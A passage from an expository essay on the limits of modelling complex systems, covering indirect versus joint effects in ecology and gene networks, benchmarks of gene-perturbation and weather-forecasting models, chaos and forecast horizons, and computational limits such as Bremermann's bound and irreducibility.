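Giordano and Altafini also offer a test for other kinds of networks. The modeller sets a lower and an upper bound for each strength and computes the response for every combination of bounds. If the response has the same sign in every combination, and the community is stable throughout the range, the sign holds for all values in between. Suppose both indirect links in the three-species case lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and *c* lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The eight combinations give changes between 0.09 and 0.61, so species 3 is certain to gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain by more than a factor of six. Users of a model that gives only a single predicted response should ask for the range.

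### Mistaking a total effect for a direct link

The calculation can also go wrong if someone fills the matrix with the results of long experiments. Those results already include the indirect effects, so inverting the matrix would count them twice. Biologists face this problem when they switch off one gene and record which others change. A changed gene may respond to the first one directly or through a long chain of other genes.

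In principle, the direct links between the parts of a system can be worked out by perturbing each part in turn. If the system is linear and the perturbations are known, inverting the table of long-run responses gives the direct links. Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, used a version of this method for 1,000 genes in human leukaemia cells. They first fitted a neural network to model how the genes affect one another, then computed the table of direct links that best reproduced the network's responses to each perturbation.

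Lorch and colleagues distinguished positive, negative and absent links in simulated linear systems with a perturbation for every gene. Their median scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.98, depending on the structure of the network (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Nobody knows the true links in real cells, so for those they checked whether perturbing the supposed cause changed the supposed effect. It did for 66 per cent of the 50 strongest links, compared with about 14 per cent of gene pairs in general.

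That is a real improvement over chance, but the check can be wrong in two ways. It can accept a direct link that doesn't exist, because a gene can also change through intermediaries. It can also reject a link that does exist if direct and indirect effects cancel, as they would for species 3 with *c* = 0.64.

### A light with two switches

All of the effects so far are sums of pairwise links, even when the routes are long. A staircase light with a switch at each end works differently, because it is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or.

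Suppose an upstairs switch and a downstairs switch can each toggle the same light, and people leave each switch up half the time, independently of the other. Someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about the other switch or about the light, which is on half the time whether the visible switch is up or down. Every pairwise correlation is zero, yet the states of any two of the three determine the third. Researchers call such dependence synergistic, because the information exists only in the combination.

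The joint effect of the two switches can also look like the effect of one switch alone. If the upstairs switch is up 90 per cent of the time, the light is on 90 per cent of the time when the downstairs switch is down, and only 10 per cent when it is up. A model with a single link, from the downstairs switch to the light, predicts quite well. But if someone fixes the upstairs switch in the down position, the model is wrong every time.

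The number of possible joint effects grows very fast with the number of parts. Twenty parts have 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million groups of three or more. Testing each of those million groups at the usual 5 per cent level would produce over 50,000 false alarms even if there were no joint effects. Pérez-Reche points out that the data needed to estimate a joint effect also grow exponentially with the size of the group, which is a separate problem from the computing required. So modellers usually need either a prior reason to suspect particular groups or an experiment that changes several parts at once and compares the result with the sum of the separate effects.

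### Order in the rule and order in the data

Pérez-Reche distinguishes two meanings of a "higher-order" interaction. The mechanistic order of a system is the smallest number *d* such that its governing rule is exactly a sum of terms that each involve at most *d* parts. For example, if species 3 changes how strongly species 2 harms species 1, the rule for species 1's growth has order three, because species 1 itself counts as one of the parts.

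The statistical order is the smallest number *k* for which the logarithm of the probability of every combination of states can be written as a sum of terms with at most *k* variables each. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add.

If all eight combinations of three yes-or-no variables occur, a model with only pairwise terms can fit their probabilities exactly if and only if two products are equal. One is the product of the probabilities of the four combinations with an even number of yeses, and the other is the same product for the four with an odd number. Suppose the staircase light has a loose contact and is in the wrong state 5 per cent of the time. With "up" and "on" as yes, the correct combinations each have probability 0.2375 and the wrong ones 0.0125, so one product is about 130,000 times the other.

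The two orders are the same for a system in thermal equilibrium, where the rule is an energy function that determines the probabilities. Away from equilibrium they can differ, and parts that affect each other only in pairs can settle into a pattern of order three. Some measures of joint dependence can be positive even when both orders are two. In Pérez-Reche's example, three small magnets form a triangle, and the force between each pair pushes the two magnets to point in opposite directions. All three pairs can't do so at once, and this conflict produces a joint dependence that isn't the sum of the pairwise dependences, even though all the forces act between pairs.

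### How a hidden variable imitates a joint effect

Leaving out a variable can make two-way links look like a joint effect. Pérez-Reche shows this with consumers that interact only by eating the same food. If the food supply adjusts quickly, its level depends on the total number of consumers.

For example, suppose the food level is 12/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the total number of consumer units. With one unit of species A, the level is 6, and adding one unit of species B lowers it to 4. If one unit of species C is already there, the level starts at 4 and adding B lowers it only to 3. An ecologist who counts only the consumers finds that C halves the harm B does to A, which is a three-way effect. If the ecologist also measures the food, the links between each species and the food are enough to explain this result.

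The community can therefore be reduced to two-way links if the model may include the food, but not if it may include only the consumers. A model without the food can use current consumer numbers alone only if the food adjusts quickly. If the food adjusts slowly, its current level depends on how many consumers there were earlier, so the model must also include past consumer numbers.

Adding variables can make almost any joint effect seem to disappear. For example, we could add a "wiring state" to the staircase, with four values, one for each combination of the switches. Each switch then has a two-way link with the wiring state, and so does the light. But the joint effect has only moved into the definition of the new variable, which would need over a million values for 20 switches. The food is a better variable to add because ecologists can measure it and change it.

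A shared influence can have a similar effect on parts that don't interact, as hot weather does on sales of ice cream and sunscreen. Usually this makes the parts redundant, meaning that each repeats some of the information in the others. Pérez-Reche cites a theorem by Abril-Bermúdez and colleagues showing that redundancy is the only possible result if the parts don't interact and a single source of bell-shaped (Gaussian) fluctuations acts on all of them in a way that doesn't vary over time. If researchers observe synergy, they can rule out this explanation, though several others remain.

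Coarse records can also make separate pairwise interactions look like a group interaction. If Ann phones Bob in the morning, Bob phones Carla at noon and Carla phones Ann in the evening, a daily log of who was in touch with whom looks the same as if the three had held one conference call.

### Why a good fit does not reveal the mechanism

Reducibility concerns how models compare with one another, while identifiability concerns whether we could tell from the available data which model produced them. Pérez-Reche treats these as separate questions because they can have different answers for the same system.

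Ecologists who fit equations to records of abundance can often explain the same record with either three-way terms or two-way terms whose strength follows a flexible curve. The simpler equation is a reasonable default, but a good fit doesn't rule out a three-way mechanism. The two models may also predict different results for an experiment that nobody has done.

In the shared-food example, a decisive experiment would top up the food to keep it at a constant level. If B then no longer harms A, with or without C, the whole effect came through the food. If B still harms A, and C still changes the amount of harm, there is a joint effect that the food does not explain. Observing the undisturbed community for longer might never separate these cases, because the food and the consumers would keep changing together. Observing the food itself, or recording events in finer time steps, can sometimes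 help.

Pérez-Reche points to models with only pairwise links in which oscillators synchronize abruptly, a behavior researchers have sometimes taken as a sign of higher-order interactions. This happens in the models if each oscillator's natural frequency is tied to how strongly it is connected.

### Ten neurons and larger groups

How much joint effects matter varies from system to system. Elad Schneidman and colleagues provided the best-known support for the pairwise view in 2006, using recordings from the vertebrate retina. For groups of about ten neurons, they built a statistical model that assumed as little as possible beyond how often each neuron fired and how often each pair fired together. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns of firing and silence, but such a model has only 55 adjustable numbers, ten for the neurons and 45 for the pairs. Pérez-Reche reports that the model was sufficient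 for groups of that size.

Later researchers found that pairwise models systematically fail as the population of neurons grows. They had to add information about the whole group, such as how often a given number of neurons fire at once. A plausible reason is that joint effects too weak to notice in a small group add up in a large one, since ten neurons contain 120 groups of three and a hundred contain 161,700. A pairwise model tested on a small sample of parts should therefore be tested again at full size. Even the original model was only shown to match a statistical pattern, so its success didn't show what would happen if someone silenced two of the neurons.

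### Changing two genes at once

Experiments on pairs of genes test joint effects more directly, because biologists intervene on both genes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used data from human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had turned up the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained seven deep-learning models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used them to predict how active other genes would be when each of the remaining 62 pairs was turned up. Five of the seven were foundation models, already trained on large collections of cell data.

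The main baseline predicted the joint effect of two genes by adding the changes caused by each gene alone, using no data on pairs. Averaged over five random splits of the data, every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

The effects are added on a logarithmic scale. If one change doubles the activity of a third gene and the other triples it, the sum predicts six times the original activity. On the ordinary scale, the increases of 100 and 200 per cent would add up to four times the original activity. The same measurement can therefore count as an interaction on one scale but not on the other, so a claim about joint effects has to specify the scale.

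Even on the logarithmic scale, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 joint effects among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4 per cent. The sum has a low average error partly because most combinations have no detectable joint effect, but by construction it misses all 5,035 that do. None of the deep-learning models found joint effects better than a baseline that always predicts no change from the untreated cells. The models seldom predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

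This is strong evidence against those seven models on that task, but much weaker evidence that interdependence can't be modelled or doesn't matter in cells. A drug developer looking for two targets that reinforce each other is interested in the rare cases that barely affect an average error.

Defenders of deep learning replied that the benchmarks were flawed. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* compares 13 ways of scoring on 14 datasets and finds that common ones, such as mean squared error, often fail to separate good predictions from uninformative ones. With better scores, the deep models beat simple averages and linear models, and in some cases the sum. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, also found that scoring matters. For single-gene changes,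 the winner on one popular score differed in 87 per cent of comparisons depending on how many genes they counted. In their corrected comparison, the best method overall was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), a fairly simple method that used existing annotations of what each gene does.

A later, larger comparison had mixed results. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 scores. For pairs of genes, sums and linear models often beat more complex methods when the training data included at least one of the two single changes. The deep-learning model PerturbNet was clearly better at identifying which genes would change, but fine-tuned foundation models underestimated reinforcing effects, as they had in the earlier study.

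Some newer models do better on pairs. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that most of a cell's gene activity stays the same whatever the experimenter does, so a general-purpose model mostly learns this background. In their test, the changed gene was harder to identify from the internal representations of three foundation models than from a standard statistical summary of the raw data. Their own model separates the background from the response to the change, and it improved predictions for unseen pairs.

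The most informative result on interdependence comes from Lorch and colleagues, who tested their model on every gene pair in two datasets, withholding each pair from training. The model predicted the spread of outcomes across cells better than each rival in roughly 80 per cent or more of cases, except that on one dataset a sum of the single-gene effects with a learned correction did about equally well. The model's advantage over the plain sum was largest where the joint outcome was unlike anything the single changes suggested. Where one gene dominated, or both did much the same thing, the plain sum was just as good.

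Their model also adds two effects together, but it does so earlier, inside the rule for how genes drive each other, and then lets the simulated cell settle into a new steady state. Because the rule is nonlinear, the combined result can differ from the sum of the separate results, as it did when the engineer changed both traffic lights. So a description of parts and interactions captured some joint effects that adding up outcomes misses. However, the method still requires each gene to appear in some training experiment, and it assumes that the cells have roughly settled by the time anyone measures them.

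### Folding a protein

Protein structure prediction is a clearer success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and amino acids far apart on the chain can touch once it folds. Whether two of them can touch depends on where many others go, so nobody can work out the shape one amino acid at a time.

Biologists had long looked to evolution for clues about which amino acids in a protein touch. If two touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so their positions vary together across related species. But two positions can also vary together because both touch a third. Researchers separated direct from indirect links with pairwise statistical models, the simplest of which invert a matrix of correlations, as ecologists invert a matrix of interactions.

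AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2021, starts from the same evolutionary evidence but learned how to use it from known protein structures. It keeps an estimate for every pair of units and repeatedly revises it using the pair's relations to each of the remaining units, because the distances among any three units must form a triangle. In a blind competition in 2020, its median error for the backbone of the chain was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

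Far more relevant evidence was available for predicting protein structure than for predicting the effects of pairs of genes. Jumper and colleagues could train AlphaFold on well over 100,000 experimentally determined structures, and huge numbers of mutations had already occurred together during evolution, with the combinations that worked surviving. The benchmark on gene pairs had 124 combinations, from a single cell line. AlphaFold also had a narrower task, which was to predict a typical resting shape for each sequence. Its developers warn that they have not validated it for predicting the effect of a mutation, and that it may return a neatly folded structure even when a mutation would make the real protein lose its folded shape.

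## Finding how far ahead a model can predict

AlphaFold predicts the shape that a protein settles into, so its prediction stays valid over time. Weather keeps changing, so a model that predicts tomorrow well may be useless for next month. A model's forecast horizon is the time after which its forecasts are no more accurate than predicting the long-run average, such as the usual temperature for that place and date. Weather is the best-measured case, because forecasters have compared their predictions with the actual weather every day for decades.

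### Errors that double

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963) studied equations that contain no randomness and whose solutions stay within bounds but never repeat. He showed that such solutions are ordinarily unstable. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come back very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, it would then roughly repeat its earlier behavior. Since it never does, small differences must grow, and two states that nobody could tell apart can lead to very different weather. This behavior is called chaos, and Lorenz demonstrated it with just three equations for a fluid heated from below.

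Small errors in a chaotic system typically grow in proportion to their size, so they double at regular intervals. If the doubling time is *d*, the starting error is *e* and the largest acceptable error is *E*, the forecast is good enough for a time

*d* × log₂(*E*/*e*).

Suppose temperature errors start at 0.5 degrees and double every two days, and a user can accept an error of 4 degrees. The error reaches that limit after three doublings, or six days. Making the starting measurement ten times more accurate allows another 3.3 doublings, or about 6.6 days. Each further 6.6 days requires another tenfold improvement, but the forecast range has no upper limit.

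The formula holds only while errors are small. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) reported that large computer models of the atmosphere mostly gave doubling times between two and four days, and that growth slows as errors get bigger. Growth stops when the forecast is no closer to the truth than a realistic state picked at random.

### Why finer measurement may stop helping

Lorenz made a stronger claim in 1969, and Palmer (2024) argues in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that Lorenz meant this claim by "the butterfly effect". Storms contain clouds, and clouds contain eddies. Errors in the position and strength of a storm double about every three days, errors in a cloud double faster, and errors in an eddy faster still. Even if every storm were measured perfectly, some eddies would be missed, and the resulting errors would spoil the forecast of the clouds and eventually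 of the storm. Lorenz's 1969 model put the limit of prediction at about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

For illustration, suppose errors in motions half the size of a storm take five days to spoil the forecast of the storm. If each halving of scale multiplies the time by 0.63, errors at a quarter of the size take 3.1 days to reach the half-size motions, errors at an eighth take 2.0 days to reach the quarter-size ones, and so on. The total is

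5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

This limit is 2.7 times the first step, however fine the measurement. If a forecaster's instruments miss only motions a sixteenth the size of the storm or smaller, the forecast can reach 11.4 days ahead. Perfect knowledge of those motions would add 2.1 days.

The figure of 0.63 depends on how much energy the wind has at each scale. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain that Lorenz assumed an energy spectrum with a slope of −5/3. The typical wind speed in an eddy of size *L* is then proportional to *L*^(1/3), so the eddy turns over in a time proportional to *L*^(2/3). Halving *L* multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, and errors in Lorenz's model spread to larger scales at a similar pace. With a steeper slope of −7/3, the factor is 0.79 and the sum is 4.8 times the first step. With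 a slope of −3, eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, so the sum grows indefinitely and, by Lorenz's reasoning, there is no limit to how far ahead a model can predict. When Leung and colleagues simulated a flow with a slope close to −3, the times still shrank at smaller scales, but more slowly.

In the real atmosphere, the measured slope is near −3 for the largest weather systems and near −5/3 below a few hundred kilometres, so the factor of 0.63 fits the small scales better than the large ones.

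When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the limit exists for the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. For two-dimensional flow, mathematicians have proved the opposite, that a small enough starting error allows a forecast as far ahead as anyone likes. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two by pointing out that viscosity smooths out the tiniest eddies, so the series does end, but at scales far too small for instruments to measure. Even measurements that fine might not remove the limit. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024) reports that the random jostling of molecules can disturb the biggest eddies within a few of their turnover times.

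Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined sets of simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit current regional forecasts before errors spread up from the smallest eddies. Where this is so, better measurements of the large scales can still improve the forecast.

### Forecasts learned from past weather

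Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. Learned models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a global record that combines past observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, and forecasters apply it repeatedly to look further ahead. *GraphCast* (2022), an early success, was more accurate on 90 per cent of 1,380 targets than the best operational systems that issue a single forecast. It took less than a minute to produce a ten-day forecast.

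*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models now outperform the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common scores, and that major forecasting centres are putting them into operation. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models have an advantage up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as modern physics-based models. Learned models are weaker on record-breaking extremes because their training data contain few or no examples of them.

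This success shows that forecasting the weather from past records takes far less data than the roughly 10³⁰ years that one older estimate called for. That estimate assumed a forecaster would search for a past state closely matching today's whole atmosphere and copy what happened next. Neural networks instead fit a smooth rule for short steps, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the networks can apply what they learned in one region to similar weather in another. But day ten is still within the usual two-week limit, so better forecasts for it don't show that the limit has moved.

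### A month of skill with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted, which earlier studies with physics-based models had mostly put at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics. They took GraphCast forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

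At ten days, the error fell by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers continued the adjustment out to 32 days. The predicted pressure patterns remained correlated with the real ones until day 33. The correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal stayed above 0.6, a common threshold for a useful forecast, until day 27.5.

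No forecaster could have issued these predictions, because finding the starting conditions required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim present the predictions as proof that such starting conditions exist. They define the limit of prediction as the time after which adjusting the starting conditions no longer reduces the error, whereas the traditional limit is the time after which two almost identical states have become as different as two random ones.

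Small differences in GraphCast's starting conditions double about once a day, so over 30 days they can grow a billionfold. This sensitivity makes the weather hard to predict, but it also lets someone who already knows the outcome steer the forecast towards it by making tiny changes to the starting conditions, which contain about 10.8 million adjustable numbers. If the new forecast matches the real weather, the changes may have brought the starting conditions closer to the true atmosphere, or they may have compensated for GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another learned model, its error on day four fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

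A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthens the doubt. For 36 starting dates, they kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each date. This cut the ten-day error by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting conditions. The fit therefore can't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong.

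Vonich and Hakim then allowed a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's gain from the new starting conditions alone dropped from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21 per cent. So most of the original gain was probably specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim say they are now less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer intrinsic limit, because they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

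### Learned models without the butterfly

GraphCast also lacks the very fast growth of tiny errors that detailed physics-based models show. Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first paper that this might be realistic, and that small-scale errors may have only a weak influence on large-scale weather. Others think the learned models are missing something.

As Palmer describes, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested this in 2023 with pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by a typical measurement error, then made the differences a thousand times smaller. In a physics-based model, the tiny differences grew very fast, which soon erased much of the benefit. In Pangu-Weather, they grew no faster than large ones, doubling about once a day. A thousandfold reduction takes about ten doublings to undo, so someone who used Pangu-Weather to estimate the value of better instruments would conclude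 that a thousandfold improvement would extend forecasts by ten days. In a 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig found the same gap in learned models of quite different designs.

Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small to large scales in all four. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of errors, but their evidence for this is weaker. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models started with differences that were already about as large as they could get. Only NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines physics with machine learning, had room for fast growth, but it showed none. The tests also used a single starting date.

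Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing growth to coarse training data. They trained networks of the same design on data of varying detail from a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the fast error growth. A network trained on only the slow variables, at longer intervals, did not, but it forecast them about seven times more accurately. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without having to track their errors.

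Errors grow fast in the toy system, but the more accurate network still lacked this growth. GraphCast's lack of fast error growth is therefore poor evidence that such growth is absent or unimportant in the atmosphere.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The version with a 24-hour step made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, errors grew much more like those in a physics-based model, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. Finer detail may not be the whole reason for the drop, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often, which also gives its own errors more chances to build up. Still, a model that makes excellent forecasts can be a bad tool for estimating how far ahead anyone could forecast.

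### What remains predictable

How far ahead a model can predict depends on what it is predicting. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain in Chicago on a given day three weeks from now may still be able to give a useful estimate of the chance of rain, the average for the season or the effect of more carbon dioxide.

Weather centres estimate probabilities with an ensemble, typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If 35 of the 50 predict rain in Chicago on Friday, the chance of rain is roughly 70 per cent. The ensemble also shows how predictable the atmosphere is on a particular day, because the forecasts separate faster when it is less predictable. Palmer reports that relief agencies now send supplies before a disaster if its probability passes a threshold they set in advance. Probability forecasts also have a time limit, because the ensemble eventually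 becomes as spread out as the weather in an ordinary year and then adds nothing to the long-run frequencies.

Seasonal averages can be predictable for longer because some parts of the system change slowly. Lorenz gave sea-surface temperature as the main example. Suppose a warm patch of ocean raises a region's winter temperatures by 1 degree, while single days vary around their average by 5 degrees. The warm patch makes little difference to the forecast for a single day. But if weather persists for about six days at a time, a 90-day winter contains about 15 independent spells, and its average varies by only 5/√15, or 1.3 degrees. A 1-degree shift is large enough to matter in a forecast of that average, and it remains predictable for as long as the ocean temperature does.

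Lorenz also distinguished forecasting how the climate will actually develop from estimating how its statistics would change if carbon dioxide doubled. The butterfly effect doesn't rule out such an estimate, which doesn't need to predict the day of any storm, but the estimate can fail for other reasons. Lorenz warned that a formula fitted to measurements from the present warm period may not hold in an ice age. Hassanzadeh and colleagues have a similar worry about learned climate models, because coarse training data may leave out physics that matters when conditions change.

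Averages can also mislead if a system has more than one long-lasting regime. Lorenz thought the climate might be like this, with glacial and interglacial periods that each persist without any obvious slow cause. Statistics from one regime would then be a poor guide to the other. Landgrebe and Smith's objection to averaging over a system's possible states is strongest in such cases.

### Measuring a horizon in another system

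The same methods work for any system with a record of forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a hospital predicts how many beds it will need, and the seasonal average is off by 20 beds on a typical day. The model is off by 6 beds one day ahead, 11 beds three days ahead and 17 a week ahead. At twelve days it is off by 20, no better than the average, so its horizon is twelve days. But if managers can tolerate an error of only 10 beds, the model is useful to them for less than three days. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses this second kind of definition, in which the predictable time horizon is the average time for which accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. Anyone quoting a horizon should therefore name the target, the score and the threshold.

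The forecasts must have been made before the outcomes were known, and the modeller must not have used those outcomes to tune the model. It also helps to compare the model with the simple rule that tomorrow will be like today, which is often hard to beat over short periods.

This gives the horizon of one model with its present data. A modeller can find out what better starting data could add by running the model twice from slightly different states and treating one run as the truth. Lorenz (1982) described this as the common practice in weather research. *Predictability in the large* refines the method by measuring how long the difference between the runs takes to pass a series of thresholds.

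For example, if the difference takes two days each to grow from 1 to 2 beds, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8, every halving of the starting error extends the forecast by two days. If those steps instead take one, two and four days, and the pattern continues for smaller errors, halving the starting error from 1 bed to half a bed adds only half a day. Halving it repeatedly from 1 bed adds at most one day in total.

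Such a test measures how errors grow in the model, which may not be how they grow in the system. Applied to Pangu-Weather, it would wrongly suggest that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Running the test on models with different levels of detail partly guards against this. Where there is no trustworthy model, a researcher can search past observations for pairs of times when the system was in nearly the same state and see how quickly the two states diverged, though close matches are rare in systems with many variables.

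A short prediction horizon also matters less to someone who can observe the system and adjust their actions often. But some long-run questions about systems such as Rule 110 cannot be answered even when the starting state is known exactly.

### How over-confidence shows

An ensemble is over-confident when its forecasts span too narrow a range. If 50 forecasts and the real outcome are equally plausible draws from the same range of possibilities, the outcome should fall outside the range of the forecasts in about 2 cases out of 51, or 4 per cent. If it falls outside 20 per cent of the time, the ensemble badly understates the uncertainty. Forecast probabilities can be checked in the same way, since events given an 80 per cent chance should happen about 80 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a study that built ensembles from Pangu-Weather by disturbing its starting conditions in three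 ways, and all three understated the uncertainty.

A single forecast can become so smooth that it obscures how uncertain the outcome is. If a storm might pass north or south of a city, a model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting a weak, blurred storm in between. That forecast can score better than a sharp storm in the wrong place, but it underestimates the strongest winds on either path. A modeller can detect this by checking whether predictions for ten days ahead vary as much as real weather does. Forecasts that vary realistically but are unrelated to the outcome have about twice the mean squared error of always predicting the long-run average.

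Good results on ordinary days can also hide over-confidence about rare ones. An ensemble that contains the outcome 96 per cent of the time could still miss most record heatwaves, because they are too rare to change the overall figure. Anyone who relies on the model for heat warnings should score the hottest days separately, choosing them by what the model predicted as well as by what happened. Choosing only days that turned out extreme would make even a well-calibrated model seem to underestimate extreme heat.

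## Deciding whether more computation or data would help

When a model's forecasts are not good enough, people usually propose a faster computer or more data. A modeller can often test both proposals easily by repeating the work with less computation or less data. Suppose a bakery's sales forecast is off by 12 loaves a day when the model learns from one year of records, by 10 with two years and by 9 with four. The second doubling of the data reduced the error by half as much as the first. If that pattern continues, further doublings would reduce the error by a total of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 loaf, so no quantity of similar records would bring it below 8. The modeller can make the same comparison for computation by using a coarser grid or fewer simulated runs.

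We can't identify the cause of a plateau like this from the plateau alone. Sceptics about models of complex systems point to several possible causes, some of which are supported by theorems. More computing helps with some of these obstacles but hardly at all with others.

### Too many states to list

A system of *n* parts with two states each has 2ⁿ joint states. With 309 parts, that is about 10⁹³ states, roughly the number of bits a computer as heavy as the Earth could process in 10 billion years.

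The second figure comes from Bremermann's *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). He reasoned that a computer of mass *m* can use at most the energy *mc²* to represent information. The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics implies that telling apart two energy levels that differ by Δ*E* takes at least *h*/Δ*E*, where *h* is Planck's constant. If the computer divides its energy into *mc²*/Δ*E* units that each carry one bit, it can read all of them once in that time. The rate is therefore at most *mc²*/*h*, whatever the size of the units. For one gram this is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, which Bremermann rounded up to 2 × 10⁴⁷.

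Bremermann called this limit a conjecture. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer, less than three times his figure. The exact value hardly matters because every added part doubles the number of states, so a computer a thousand times as fast can list the states of only ten more parts.

Good models rarely involve listing every state of a system. Suppose 309 switches stand in a row, and each pair of neighbours has a score that depends on both their positions. To find the setting with the highest total, a program can work along the row and store only two numbers at each switch, the best total so far if that switch is up and the best if it is down. Each of the 308 links between neighbours takes four additions, so the whole search takes 1,232. The switches are interdependent, since the best position for one depends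 on its neighbours. The program doesn't have to check all 10⁹³ combinations because each switch affects distant ones only through the switches in between.

Bremermann mentioned one such method, the simplex method, which solves problems with linear constraints without trying every possibility. He also pointed out that evolution is subject to the same limit. Ten thousand genes with two variants each have about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, so evolution can't have produced today's organisms by trying them all.

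The number of possible combinations is a serious obstacle when large groups of parts have joint effects and nobody knows which groups matter. In Bremermann's smallest example, an organism has a fitness of ½. Changing either of two genes alone reduces it to 0, while changing both raises it to 1. A search that changes one gene at a time never finds the improvement. Testing two genes together is easy, but if an improvement requires the right 20 changes out of 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ sets to try. Evidence about which genes work together would then help far more than a faster computer.

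### Processes with no short cut

A model can also be small and still take a long time to run. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) treated physical processes as computations, whose outcomes can always be found by simulating every step. His principle of computational irreducibility is that for most non-trivial systems there is no faster way. Rule 128, the automaton in which a run of black cells loses one cell at each end per step, does have a shortcut. A run of 1,000 cells has 1,000 − 2*t* left after *t* steps, so we can calculate that 200 remain after 400 steps without running the model.

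*Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out a gap in the simple definition of computational irreducibility, under which the only way to know step *n* is to go through all the earlier steps. Someone might reach step *n* through a series of slightly different steps, which would save no time but would technically count as another way. Zwirn and Delahaye closed this gap with a new definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). They proved that if a process is irreducible in their sense, no computation of its *n*th state is faster than simulating it.

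Their theorem doesn't identify which processes are irreducible. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) raises the question of whether a short cut is absent or just unknown. People who apply the idea to society have even less evidence. For example, Uricchio and Scagliola (2026), in *Governing the Rule Space*, use irreducibility to think about regulating quantum technologies, but they assume it and say that nobody has demonstrated it for legal systems.

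Even if a process is certainly irreducible, so that no formula gives the answer, a simulation can still forecast it. If the process takes one step per second and a computer simulates a million steps per second, one second of computing gives a forecast 11.6 days ahead. Forecasting twice as far ahead takes twice as much computing time and, if the process is also chaotic, more accurate starting data. The computing time becomes a problem when someone has to compare thousands of long runs, for example to choose among thousands of policies. A coarser description may then help, as it did for some of Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata.

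### A particle that works as a computer

Simulation can show what happens within a million steps, but it may never show whether something will ever happen. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

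In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) extended this result to a single moving particle. He started from a Turing machine, an idealised computer in which a control unit moves along an endless tape and reads or changes one symbol at a time. He stored the whole tape in the particle's position.

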